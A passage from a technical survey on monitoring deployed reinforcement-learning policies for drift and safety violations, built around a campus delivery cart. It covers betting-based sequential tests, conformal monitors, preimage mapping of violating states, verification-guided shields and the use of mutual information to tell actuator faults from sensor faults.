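Timans and colleagues compute the betting rate from the mean μ and variance σ² of past losses as (μ − ε)/(σ² + (μ − ε)²), kept between 0 and 1/(2ε). The method therefore stops betting while the average loss is below the limit, so the score does not fall. The formula is an approximation for small bets, and it keeps bets small when violations are rare. Even if the cart's monitor already had the correct mean and variance for a violation rate of 2%, the formula would give λ ≈ 0.8, and the alarm would take about 530 decisions instead of 280.

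The experiments tested the method on three prediction tasks in which the data changed gradually. In the first, an image classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles had to flag images of house numbers as foreign, and their share of the stream rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. The second used a land-use classifier trained on satellite images from 2002–2012 and monitored on images from 2013–2017. The third used about 12,000 recordings from a ship's gas turbine whose compressor slowly wore out. The experiments monitored about a hundred settings of each predictor's adjustable threshold in parallel, with ε and δ both set to 0.1.

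The baseline in the comparison below is a simple rule that raises an alarm when the recent average loss exceeds the limit. Both methods used a window of the last 50 steps. Delays are averages, measured in steps, and a setting is "unreliable" if it gave false alarms in more than 10% of 50 runs.

| Task | Simple average: delay | Simple average: unreliable settings | Betting score: delay | Betting score: unreliable settings |
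|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign images | 77 | 71% | 349 | 0% |
| Satellite images | 101 | 6% | 239 | 0% |
| Ship's turbine | 146 | 9% | 394 | 0% |

The betting score took two to five times as long but produced no false alarms in these runs, although the bound would have permitted some. Using ten observations per step cut the delay for foreign images from 349 steps to 176, though each step then used ten labels. The window also affected the delay, which was 1,416 steps on the turbine without one. Timans and colleagues derive a worst-case delay that grows with the time before the shift, because the score needs time to recover after normal behaviour, as it did for the cart. Ville's inequality still holds if the window only guides the size of the bets, but dropping old factors from the score itself would void the bound.

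The method needs the true loss after every decision. Timans and colleagues tested it on classifiers and a regression model, not on a reinforcement-learning policy. The guarantee also covers each threshold setting separately, so watching a hundred settings raises the chance of a false alarm, just as watching several regions does.

### WATCH: allowing for harmless changes

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to avoid alarms about changes that do no harm. Their method starts from a predictor and a calibration set of past inputs with known correct answers. For each new case it measures the prediction error and computes a *conformal p-value*, roughly the share of calibration errors at least as large as the new one. If new and old cases come from the same distribution, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If errors have grown, small values become common. The bet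 multiplies the score by

1 + e(p − 0.5), with e equal to −1, 0 or 1.

With e = −1, a very small p multiplies the score by almost 1.5, and a p near 1 multiplies it by about 0.5. The multiplier averages 1 over all values of p, so the bet is fair and Ville's inequality applies.

This basic version, a *conformal martingale*, also reacts when the mix of inputs changes, even if the predictions stay good. WATCH therefore uses a small classifier, trained to tell new inputs from old ones, to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. A second score tracks the inputs alone, and the reweighting begins when that score passes a threshold. If both scores are high, the inputs have probably moved too far from the calibration data for reweighting to help. If only the main score is high, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed. For the cart, this distinction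 roughly matches the split between visits and behaviour.

Using data from a survey of medical spending, Prinster and colleagues shifted the inputs after 500 of 3,000 test cases in a way that made the predictor's error ranges more reliable. The unweighted score raised an alarm anyway, but the weighted one did not. In another test, they brightened photographs. WATCH raised no alarm at the mild and medium levels but did at the most severe level, with 70% of the images altered.

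When the relation itself changed harmfully, WATCH needed an average of 116 cases to detect the change on the medical survey, 190 on bicycle rentals and 173 on superconductor data, at a 1% false-alarm bound. An earlier betting test that tracks the error rate directly needed 537, 603 and 803. WATCH was faster partly because it uses the size of each error, while the earlier test records only whether the error exceeded a limit. For the cart, WATCH would suit a graded measure such as speed near people. If the data recorded only whether a violation occurred, one violation could multiply WATCH's score by at most 1.5, compared with 5 for the likelihood-ratio bet.

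WATCH also has a variant, the *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure*, for operators who can accept an occasional false alarm. It in effect starts a new gambler at every step and adds up their wealth, so a long quiet period no longer delays detection. It guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms instead of limiting the probability of ever raising one. With an average of at least 20,000 cases between false alarms, the detection delays fell to 102, 156 and 143. On the cart, the same setting would guarantee an average of only 33 minutes between false alarms, because the cart makes 20,000 decisions in that time.

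Oda re-implemented WATCH and found that it detected abrupt rule changes after 34 to 51 cases. It missed three of five subtler changes and took 821 and 5,506 cases to detect the other two. On two of the five streams with no change, it raised false alarms at every threshold Oda tried. Oda's version used a different alarm statistic, so these false alarms do not contradict the 1% bound, but they suggest that the weights can become unstable.

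Like the method of Timans and colleagues, WATCH needs the correct answers, and it was tested on neural-network predictors, not a policy. It also requires that the next observation, given the collection of past ones, not depend on their order, a condition Prinster and colleagues added in a correction to their theory. Successive states of a cart fail this condition because the next state depends on the latest one, but whole deliveries might satisfy it.

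### Dependence, rare violations and missing labels

Violations within a run tend to come in bursts. Suppose the cart's usual 12 fast steps per delivery all occur in a row, as it passes one group of people. The rate is still 0.4%, but the burst multiplies the score by 5¹², or about 244 million. If the burst comes within the first 900 or so decisions, the alarm goes off although nothing has drifted. Ville's inequality allows decisions to depend on each other, but it requires the chance of a violation, given everything so far, to stay at or below the baseline. Bursts break this condition because the chance of a fast step is far higher just after another one.

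The usual approach is to treat each run as one observation. If the share of deliveries that exceed the allowance rises from 5% to 25%, a likelihood-ratio bet takes about 20 deliveries, or an hour and forty minutes, to raise an alarm.

In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) developed a test that uses data from whole runs but can raise an alarm partway through one. It monitors rewards, which they showed stay correlated over hundreds of steps for a fixed policy on the half-cheetah. The test records many runs under normal conditions, estimates how rewards at different steps vary together, and gives less weight to noisy steps. To set the threshold, it simulates the entire monitoring period many times by stringing together whole runs drawn at random from the records, which preserves the dependence within runs. They chose a threshold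 that produced false alarms in 5% of the simulated periods of 30 or 50 runs, and the rate in fresh runs was close to that.

On a task in which the policy balances a pendulum, Greenberg and Mannor raised the cost of control to as much as three times its normal value. The weighted test detected the change every time, usually within a few runs, while a test on the plain average reward never did. In a summary of the work, Greenberg says the method mainly assumes that runs are independent and alike, and that the recorded runs are valid. The assumption that runs are alike would hold less well on a campus that is busier at noon than in the evening. The cart's reward is also a problematic signal because it favours speed, so it can rise as safety falls. However, the same test can run on a record of costs, because it works for any signal that repeats from run to run.

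The cart's test takes longer when violations are rare. If the baseline is one violation in 100,000 decisions and the rate rises fivefold, the test takes about 114,000 decisions, or more than three hours of driving. It still needs five or six violations, which may be tolerable for speeding but not for collisions.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can raise an alarm before any violation. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the state that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and is not expected to rise as the system runs. If a run starts where B = 0.05, for example, its chance of ever becoming unsafe is at most 5%. Engineers can learn such a function from data, but the guarantee fails if the surroundings change. At each step, the monitor multiplies its score by 1 + λΔB, where ΔB is the latest change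 in B and λ is a positive weight, so a persistent rise in B leads to an alarm. In a test on a robot policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements, the alarms triggered a preset intervention, which reduced the number of unsafe runs. The monitoring took 0.43 milliseconds per step. An alarm means that the certificate no longer fits the system, which may not lead to a violation.

Sensors can record speed and distance, but a person may have to judge whether the cart blocked a wheelchair user, so some violations may go unlabelled. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many generated by a second model, and uses the true ones to correct for the second model's errors. The bound on false alarms holds even if the second model is poor, but its labels are then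 less useful.

Their method also accounts for uncertainty about the baseline by raising an alarm only if a cautious low estimate of the current risk exceeds a cautious high estimate of the original risk by more than a set tolerance. If the cart's baseline of 0.4% comes from 12 violations in a single delivery, the true rate could plausibly be 0.7%. Using 0.7% as the baseline roughly doubles the delay in detecting a rise to 2%.

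### Watching states and actions

Other detectors look for changes in the environment rather than for violations. They need no labels, and researchers have tried several of them on reinforcement-learning policies.

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, apply betting to the states themselves. Their monitor starts from a model that gives a range for each transition probability, and the bets must be fair for every probability in the range. In their example, an agent walks along a line, and the model gives each move a 65% to 85% chance of success. Wind then raises the true chance to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. For a move to the right, the monitor multiplies its score by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip. The expected factor under the model is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4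 = 0.995. In the wind, the score grows and reaches 100 after about 103 moves to the right.

The example also shows that pooling all moves can hide a violation. If the agent moves left and right equally often, 75% of its moves succeed, which is well within the range, so a monitor that ignores direction will miss the wind. Testing every state separately can leave too little data for each test, because a policy may visit each state only a few times per run. Kurečka and colleagues instead pool evidence across similar transitions, using features the designer chooses to define similarity. They also average the scores of many different bets, which is valid because an average of valid scores is also a valid score. Across 925 monitoring problems in 23 environments, their method generally detected mismatches sooner than existing monitors, and good features greatly reduced the number it missed.

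*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) computes only two numbers for each state dimension over a recent window: the average, and how closely the latest reading resembles the earlier ones. An anomaly detector for each dimension scores the pair, and DEEDEE averages the scores. It needed about 600 times less computation than a predecessor with 794 features per dimension, and was about five percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives. Fang and Zdun (2024), in *Detecting Environment Drift in Reinforcement Learning Using a Gaussian Process*, train a statistical model to predict the policy's actions and monitor the model's prediction error. This method did better than three alternatives in four environments with continuous actions.

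Lee and Shim compare sequences of states by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. In a maze of 25 cells, they added four levels of noise to the transition probabilities and compared 1,000 runs at each level with runs from the original maze. With a policy that always chose the same action in a given cell, seven of their ten measures detected the lowest noise level, and all ten detected the other three. They used ordinary significance tests, so an operator who repeated the comparison every day would face the false-alarm problem described above.

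Their results also show that a change in the surroundings is not the same as drift in violations. The test detected the change in surroundings at the second noise level with great confidence, even though the runs were on average closer to the best path there (2.19 edits away) than in the original maze (2.65).

### When the type of drift decides whether to retrain

Oda tested whether knowing the type of drift before retraining a classifier is useful. In some streams the rule linking inputs to labels changed halfway through, and in others only the inputs changed. One strategy retrained after every alarm, using 2,000 labels. Another retrained only if the monitor identified a change in the rule.

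When one kind of rule changed, both strategies reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for an unretrained classifier. When only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%, while the selective strategy used no labels and stayed at 89.4%. However, the diagnosis depends on timely labels. When Oda delayed them by 1,000 cases, it took 2,300 cases to detect a changed rule instead of 1,300. The delay did not affect the detection of changed inputs.

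The selective strategy does not carry over directly to a policy under constraints. A classifier that is right about each kind of input stays right when the mix of inputs changes, but the cart can exceed its allowance just because it visits some states more often. The operator might then reroute the cart, or retrain it to be more careful among pedestrians than it was at release.

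## Collision-avoidance and control benchmarks: mapping the states where a policy breaks a rule

A regional test can raise an alarm about pedestrian areas only if someone has already defined them as a region. Operators can choose regions by intuition, but it is better to use recorded runs, which contain the states that preceded past violations, or to search the policy's neural network for states in which it would break a rule, including states that no run has reached. Researchers have developed both approaches mainly on small benchmarks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or steering one aircraft away from another. Operators should fix the regions before a sequential test begins, because drawing them around the latest cluster of violations would invalidate the test's bound on false alarms.

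### SMARLA: grouping states by their action values

SMARLA, the early-warning monitor from 2023, uses recorded runs. It works with policies trained by Q-learning, which estimate the future reward of each available action, its *Q-value*, and take the action with the highest. Zolfagharian and colleagues treat two states as equivalent if the policy values every action similarly in both. For a chosen width d, states s and s′ belong to the same group if

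⌈Q(s, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s′, a)/d⌉ for every action a,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. With d = 5, a state with Q-values of 12 and 8 falls into the same group as one with 14 and 6, since both pairs become 3 and 2. On the pole-balancing task, this reduced about 425,000 recorded states to 1,659 groups.

To build the monitor, they ran each policy a few thousand times from random starting states and labelled every run safe or unsafe. They recorded which groups each run visited as a list of ones and zeros. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the label from the list. In operation, the monitor updates the list at every step, and the forest estimates the probability that the run will end in a violation. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95% interval around this probability reaches 50%.

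The table gives the results for 1,000 new runs on each task.

| Task | Violation | Unsafe runs predicted | False alarms | Average step of the alarm | Average steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Cart moves too far from the centre | 99 of 99 | 11 | 41 | 105 |
| Mountain-Car | Car crosses the left border | 132 of 132 | 2 | 21 | 74 |
| Highway Driving | Collision | 40 of 59 | 46 | 4 | 3 |

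The two simpler tasks leave plenty of time to intervene. On the highway, the average warning comes only three steps before the collision, and about half of the warnings are false. A stricter rule, which uses the lower end of the interval instead of the upper, gave no false alarms on Cart-Pole, but the average warning came later, at step 57.

These tests also contained many more violations than an operator would hope to see after release. About one Cart-Pole run in ten was unsafe. If only one in 1,000 were unsafe, the same false-alarm rate of about 1.2% would produce about 12 false alarms for every correct one. The interval reflects disagreement among the trees, so it does not limit the chance of a false alarm as Ville's inequality does. Some newer early-warning monitors do limit it, including the barrier-certificate monitor that Cao and colleagues described in 2026.

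SMARLA locates unsafe states only coarsely. It groups states with similar Q-values, and the groups that appear mostly in unsafe runs indicate where trouble starts, but the states within a group may be far apart. The method also needs a fixed set of discrete actions, so a continuous steering angle would have to become a few choices. Drift is a further problem because a frozen network assigns the same Q-values to the same states even after a vehicle's brakes wear. SMARLA therefore keeps those states in the same groups, although some have become dangerous, and engineers would need to label new runs and retrain the monitor.

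### Finding every violating state

An analyst with access to the policy network does not have to wait for violations. Let f be the network, X the set of states under study, and Y the set of outputs that break the rule. The *enumeration problem* is to find

Γ = { x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ Y },

which is the set of all states in X for which the network's output breaks the rule. (Mathematicians call Γ the *preimage* of Y.) In their survey, Marzari and colleagues use the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. X contains the sensor readings that such an obstacle could produce, with a margin for noise, and Y contains every output in which "forward" scores at least as high as "left" and "right".

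Ordinary verification only establishes whether any input breaks a rule. If one does, the verifier returns a single counterexample, which could be an isolated flaw or part of a large faulty region. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) estimates how large that region is, using examples that include ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that consists of 45 neural networks. Under one of the system's rules, when an intruding aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must never have the highest of the five scores, which would make it the least preferred advice. Of the networks, 34 break this rule. For one of them, the paper estimates with at least 99% confidence that between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs covered by the rule violate it.

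### Splitting and bounding: an example with two inputs

Suppose a simplified cart policy reads only the distance d to the nearest person, in metres, and the cart's current speed v, in metres per second. It commands a target speed of

f(d, v) = 0.5 + 0.75 × max(0, d + v − 3) − 0.5 × max(0, d − 2).

This is a neural network with two hidden units, one for each "max" term. Suppose X contains distances from 1 to 3 metres and speeds from 0 to 2, and the rule is that the target speed must not exceed 1.

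To bound the output over a range of states, the analyst replaces each term with its smallest and largest values. Over all of X, the first "max" term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.5 + 1.5 − 0 = 2. Because this range includes values above and below 1, the analyst cuts X into smaller boxes and repeats the calculation.

| Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Bounds on target speed | Result |
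|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0–2 | 0 to 2 | Undecided, cut into quarters |
| 1–2 | 0–1 | 0.5 to 0.5 | All states comply |
| 1–2 | 1–2 | 0.5 to 1.25 | Undecided |
| 2–3 | 1–2 | 0 to 2 | Undecided |
| 2–3 | 0–1 | 0 to 1.25 | Undecided, cut at 2.5 m |
| 2–2.5 | 0–1 | 0.25 to 0.875 | All states comply |
| 2.5–3 | 0–1 | 0 to 1 | All states comply |
| 2.75–3 | 1.75–2 | 1.125 to 1.625 | All states violate |

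Smaller boxes give tighter bounds. In the box from 2 to 3 metres at speeds below 1, the true maximum is 0.75, but the first bound was 1.25. The calculation had combined the largest value of one term with the smallest value of the other, and no single state produces both. Splitting the box once more was enough to prove that all of it complies.

The last row is a small piece of Γ, and further cuts reveal the rest. This example is simple enough to work out Γ exactly by hand. It is a four-sided region for people 2 to 3 metres away and a small triangle for people slightly closer, which together cover 5/36 of X, or 13.9%. In both, the cart is moving at more than 1.3 metres per second, so the fault is that the policy doesn't slow down enough when the cart is already going fast.

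### Why exact enumeration is intractable

Each hidden unit of this kind is either off, with output zero, or on, with an output that changes linearly with its input. For a fixed on-off pattern, the network is linear and the violating states form a region with flat sides. An exact method can check the patterns one by one. The cart's network has two units and at most four patterns, but a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

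A cleverer method is unlikely to avoid this growth in every case. Even finding one violating input is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on all networks would also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. Counting violations is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions. The proof by Marzari and colleagues turns each logical formula into a network and a rule, so that every way of making the formula true corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast way to count violations would therefore also be a fast way to count the formula's solutions. Listing Γ is #P-hard because it is at least as hard as counting, since adding up the sizes of the listed regions gives the count.

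Exact counting is slow even for small networks. The exact counter uses a verifier to check whether a box of states contains violating states, complying states, or both, and cuts the box in half if it contains both. For networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, this took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs and the same hidden layers, the counter had not finished after 24 hours.

### Three approximate methods

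*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approximates Γ with regions that it proves correct. For each box of states, it computes a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on the network's output. If an output above zero means a violation, every state where the lower bound is above zero violates the rule. These states form an inner map, which lies inside Γ. Every state where the upper bound is at most zero complies, and removing these states leaves an outer map that contains all of Γ. PREMAP splits the box with the largest estimated gap between the map and Γ, either along an input or at the point where a hidden unit switches on. On a parking task with two inputs, exact enumeration took more than 3,100 seconds, while PREMAP took about one second to find three or four regions that covered 92% to 96% of the exact set.

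*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents **ε-ProVe**, which replaces the proof with random sampling. The method draws n random states from a box and runs the network on each. It marks the box safe if the network complies with the rule in every sampled state, and unsafe if it violates the rule in every one. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum box size.

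If less than a share R of the states in a box comply, the probability that n random states from it all comply is less than Rⁿ. For R = 99.5%, 1,379 samples keep this probability below 0.1%. Any of the many boxes in a map could pass by chance, so the researchers used 3,500 samples per box, which is enough for 10,000 boxes. On a two-input network that had taken the exact counter 234 minutes, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to find 335 safe boxes covering 78.5% of the states, compared with an exact safe share of 79.1%.

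The method also guarantees that it will cover a minimum fraction of the target set, but this fraction falls quickly as the number of inputs grows. If the set divides into boxes that are all at least ten times as wide as the smallest permitted box, the guaranteed fraction is 0.8 raised to the number of inputs, which is 64% for two inputs and 17% for eight.

**RF-ProVe** is designed to produce fewer, larger boxes. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) sample 20,000 states, label each by whether it belongs to the target set, and train many shallow decision trees on the labels. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a box. If a leaf contains only members of the target set, RF-ProVe draws new samples from its box and keeps the box only if they all belong too. It checks again because a leaf with few examples can contain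 only members by chance. On a moon-landing task, this second check reduced the share of the mapped volume that lay outside the target set from 3.5% to 0.3%. On pole balancing it made little difference (0.39% without the check and 0.3% with it).

RF-ProVe sets the sample size for each box separately and does not adjust for the number of boxes. With 300 candidate boxes, the chance that at least one substandard box passes could be as high as 30%, although the overall errors in the experiments stayed within the intended limit.

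### Four methods on four tasks

Marzari and colleagues compared the three methods with exact enumeration. VCAS is a collision-avoidance system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. LunarLander is the moon-landing task, and in Dubin's rejoin an aircraft must rejoin another in formation. The target coverage was 90% for VCAS and Dubin's rejoin and 75% for the other two. "Error" is the share of the mapped volume outside the target set.

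| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
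| LunarLander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

Exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds on the aircraft task, and the networks for the other three tasks were too large for it. The two probabilistic methods covered about 90% of the same set in less than a second. The approximate methods differed most on Dubin's rejoin, where PREMAP and ε-ProVe both missed the coverage target and ε-ProVe ran into memory problems after nearly 5,000 boxes. RF-ProVe wasn't always the fastest, but it produced the fewest regions on all three control tasks, which helps if engineers have to read the map.

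PREMAP's disadvantage may be smaller now. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, PREMAP2, that ran at least ten times as fast on control tasks. But PREMAP2 still exceeded a ten-minute limit when computing an inner map for Dubin's rejoin, even over a narrower range of states than in the table.

The original experiments mapped the states in which a network picks a particular action, such as pushing the cart left, although the survey describes the results as coverage of the "unsafe" set. The mathematics is identical, so the experiments test the speed of the methods just as well, but they provide no evidence about how often these policies break safety rules.

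The best set to map also depends on how the analyst will use the map. An inner map of the violating states is enough to find examples for retraining, where missing a tenth of those states does little harm. A safety barrier built from the same map would fail to block the missing tenth. For a barrier, the analyst can instead use an outer map of the violating states, or make an inner map of the complying states and treat everything else as suspect.

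### What a map of single decisions leaves out

A map covers every state in X, including those the policy never visits. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies for a simple navigation task called Particle World and examined the best five. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. In another evaluation, the same policies collided at rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these rates are shares of runs, each policy was more likely than not to complete 100 trials without a collision, and the verifier found a real weakness that testing had missed. But a verifier can also return a state that no run would produce.

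These methods also examine one decision at a time. In the earlier example of the cart that brakes too late, a map of target speeds within 3 metres of the person shows no fault, because by then the policy commands a low speed.

Engineers can often deal with this by writing the dynamics into the rule. With the brakes in that example, a cart at speed v (above 1) must start braking at v² + 2 metres, so the rule becomes "brake fully whenever d ≤ v² + 2". The methods above can check this rule one decision at a time, using small boxes to approximate the curved boundary. If wear halves the braking power, the condition becomes d ≤ 2v² + 1. The map is then out of date even though the network has not changed, because Γ now also contains the states between the old and new distances in which the policy is not yet braking fully.

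This approach requires a known formula for the dynamics and a rule that covers only a short horizon. Methods that follow the policy and its environment over many steps can handle more general rules, but Marzari and colleagues identify scale as the main obstacle for these methods, because the number of possible runs grows quickly.

Policies with memory are even harder to map because they act on both the current observation and an internal state h that summarises what they have seen. Such a policy could brake correctly for a person in view but fail to brake for someone behind a pillar whom h no longer records. The analyst therefore has to search over pairs of observations and internal states. Only some values of h can arise from a real history, and no efficient method is known for describing them exactly. If the analyst allows too many, the map will include violations that could never happen.

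### Turning the map into a list of priorities

The size of a region in Γ is a poor guide to its importance, since the policy may rarely go there. The visitation distribution supplies the missing weights. Björklund and colleagues let the user give each sampled state x a weight w(x), and measure a region B by

Σ w(x)·[x in B] / Σ w(x),

where [x in B] is 1 if the state lies in the region and 0 otherwise. If the weights are proportional to the visitation distribution, the result is the share of time the policy spends in B. (The distribution is relative to X, so the analyst must multiply by the time spent in X to get a share of all decisions.)

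Suppose the simplified cart's log contains the following visits before and after the hospital opens its new entrance.

| Violating region | Share of X by volume | Decisions per delivery before | Decisions per delivery after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People 2–3 m away, cart moving fast | 12.5% | 6 | 8 |
| People under 2 m away, cart near top speed | 1.4% | 1 | 24 |

The first region has nine times the volume of the second, but after the change the policy visits the second three times as often as the first. Engineers who plan to retrain the policy from violating regions should start with the second region, which accounts for 23 of the 25 extra violations. The ranking by visits changes with the surroundings, so the operator needs to update the weights even if the policy is frozen and the map is still correct.

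Weighting can make the estimates unreliable. If the policy spends 90% of its time in 1% of the volume of X and the analyst samples X evenly, only one sample in a hundred falls where the policy usually is. The standard measure of this problem is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw². Here it is about 1.2% of the number of samples drawn, so 10,000 samples are equivalent to about 120. Björklund and colleagues suggest roughly 1% as a warning level. When a log is available, it is simpler to count how many logged states fall in each region.

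A sequential test can also use these counts. For a frozen policy and a rule about single decisions, every visit to a region of Γ is a violation, so the monitor needs no further labels. It can track each region separately and raise an alarm when visits to one become more frequent. Regions with no visits should still be monitored, because drift may bring the policy to them later. Some regions should also get more weight than their visit counts alone would give them, for instance those where a violation would injure somebody.

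### Verification-guided shielding

Operators can use a map without retraining the policy. A *shield* is a separate program that checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any that would break the rule. In Particle World, a shield prevented all collisions for all five policies, but checking every decision made computing time 31 to 40 times as long. The shield replaced only 5% to 11% of actions, so most checks were unnecessary.

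Corsi and colleagues therefore switch the shield on only in states where the policy might break the rule:

1. ε-ProVe divides the state space into boxes that are probably safe and boxes that contain violations.
2. An exact verifier checks every box marked safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box moves to the unsafe list.
3. A clustering program merges neighbouring unsafe boxes, of which Particle World had about 60,000 on average. The merged boxes may include some safe states, which costs computing time but not safety.
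4. A logic program can compress the list further. This made the lookup slightly slower in practice, so the researchers left it out of the timing tests.
5. While the policy runs, the system looks up each state and calls the shield only if the state lies in an unsafe region.

The second step took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors, whereas ε-ProVe took between four and eight minutes. But the second step runs only once for each policy and rule, and it replaces a statistical guarantee with a proof.

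In Particle World, the shield was then active for 29% to 45% of decisions, and the computing time fell to between 13 and 22 times that of the unshielded policy. In a second task, a robot had to navigate without a map. Three of the five policies for this task needed the shield for less than 4% of decisions, and the other two needed it for more than half. The researchers skipped the exact verifier on this task to save time, so the safe regions have only the statistical guarantee.

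Even the reduced shield was active several times as often as it had to intervene. With one Particle World policy, it was active for 44.5% of decisions, although the always-on shield had replaced only 5.3% of that policy's actions. Some of this excess comes from merging boxes, and some from boxes that contain both safe and unsafe states. When the shield intervenes, it picks a safe action that may not be the best one for the task.

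A shield could protect people while engineers retrain a policy that has drifted. If the rule changes, they can compute a new map and shield for the same policy. However, the shield requires a logical statement of the rule and a model of how the system moves. If that model still describes new brakes, the shield will allow actions that are unsafe for a cart with worn brakes.

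## Robot arms and faulty actuators: finding the action dimension responsible

A map of violating states shows where a policy breaks a rule. When an action has several dimensions, engineers also need to know which one is responsible. If a robot arm swings too close to a person, a worn shoulder joint may have overshot, or the policy may have commanded the swing. Repairing the joint would solve the first problem, but the second requires changing the policy.

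We need to find out both whether the machine failed to carry out the commanded action and whether the policy commanded a forbidden one. Both can happen at once, and one can hide the other. Suppose the delivery cart may not exceed 1 metre per second. If the policy commands 1.2 but a weak motor delivers only 0.9, the cart stays within the limit only until somebody replaces the motor.

Logging commanded and executed actions side by side is the easiest way to tell a faulty actuator from a faulty policy. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting abnormal conditions in reinforcement learning, logs both for a simulated stuck actuator. After the fault begins, the machine intermittently repeats one fixed action while the policy keeps issuing new commands, so the two records diverge. Real machines often don't measure the executed action directly, so engineers have to infer it from how the state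 changes.

### Mutual information between states, actions and next states

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty of a quantity X is its *entropy*, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measured in bits. The mutual information between states and actions is

I(S; A) = H(S) + H(A) − H(S, A),

where H(S, A) is the entropy of the pair. It is zero if the action is unrelated to the state. I(A; S′), between the action and the next state, has the same form.

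Suppose the cart's path is blocked half the time, and the policy commands braking exactly when it is blocked. The mutual information between state and action, I(S; A), is then 1 bit. If the cart slows exactly when commanded, the mutual information between action and next state, I(A; S′), is also 1 bit. If the brakes instead do the opposite of the command in a random 10% of steps, I(A; S′) falls to 1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits, while I(S; A) stays at 1. If the brakes work but the sensor misreads the path 10% of the time, I(S; A) falls to 0.53 and I(A; S′) stays at 1. In principle, then, an actuator fault can be distinguished from a sensor fault by comparing the two values.

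In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) tried this on a simulated robot arm that moves its hand to a target. Each action has three dimensions, the hand's displacement along x, y and z. To count how often states and actions occur together, they divided the distance to the target into 10 bins per direction and each action dimension into 7 levels, giving 1,000 possible states and 343 possible actions.

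They trained the policy for 200,000 steps, froze it and ran it for another 20,000. Halfway through that run, they began adding Gaussian noise to either the observations, to imitate a failing sensor, or the actions, to imitate a failing actuator. They computed each measure over a sliding window of 2,000 steps. The table gives the change in each measure, in bits, for noise with a variance of 0.1.

| Measure | Noise on actions | Noise on observations |
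|---|---|---|
| State and action, I(S; A) | +0.003 | −0.058 |
| Action and next state, I(A; S′) | −0.177 | −0.668 |
| State–action pair and next state, I(S, A; S′) | −0.119 | −0.589 |
| State and next state, I(S; S′) | −0.80 | −1.83 |
| Entropy of states, H(S) | −0.034 | −0.093 |
| Entropy of actions, H(A) | −0.049 | −0.218 |

Reid and colleagues conclude that an actuator fault makes next states less predictable but leaves the link between state and action intact, whereas a sensor fault reduces every measure sharply.

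Under sensor noise, I(S; A) fell by only 0.058 bits, about 2% of the 2.83 bits that state and action shared at the end of training. This is a small drop for the measure that should best reveal sensor noise, and smaller than the abstract's phrase "pronounced drops in state-action coupling" suggests. The reason may be that the log contains the sensor's reading rather than the true position, which would fit the results. The policy's action would still follow from the logged state, so I(S; A) would hardly change, but the next reading would be noisy, so I(A; S′) would fall.

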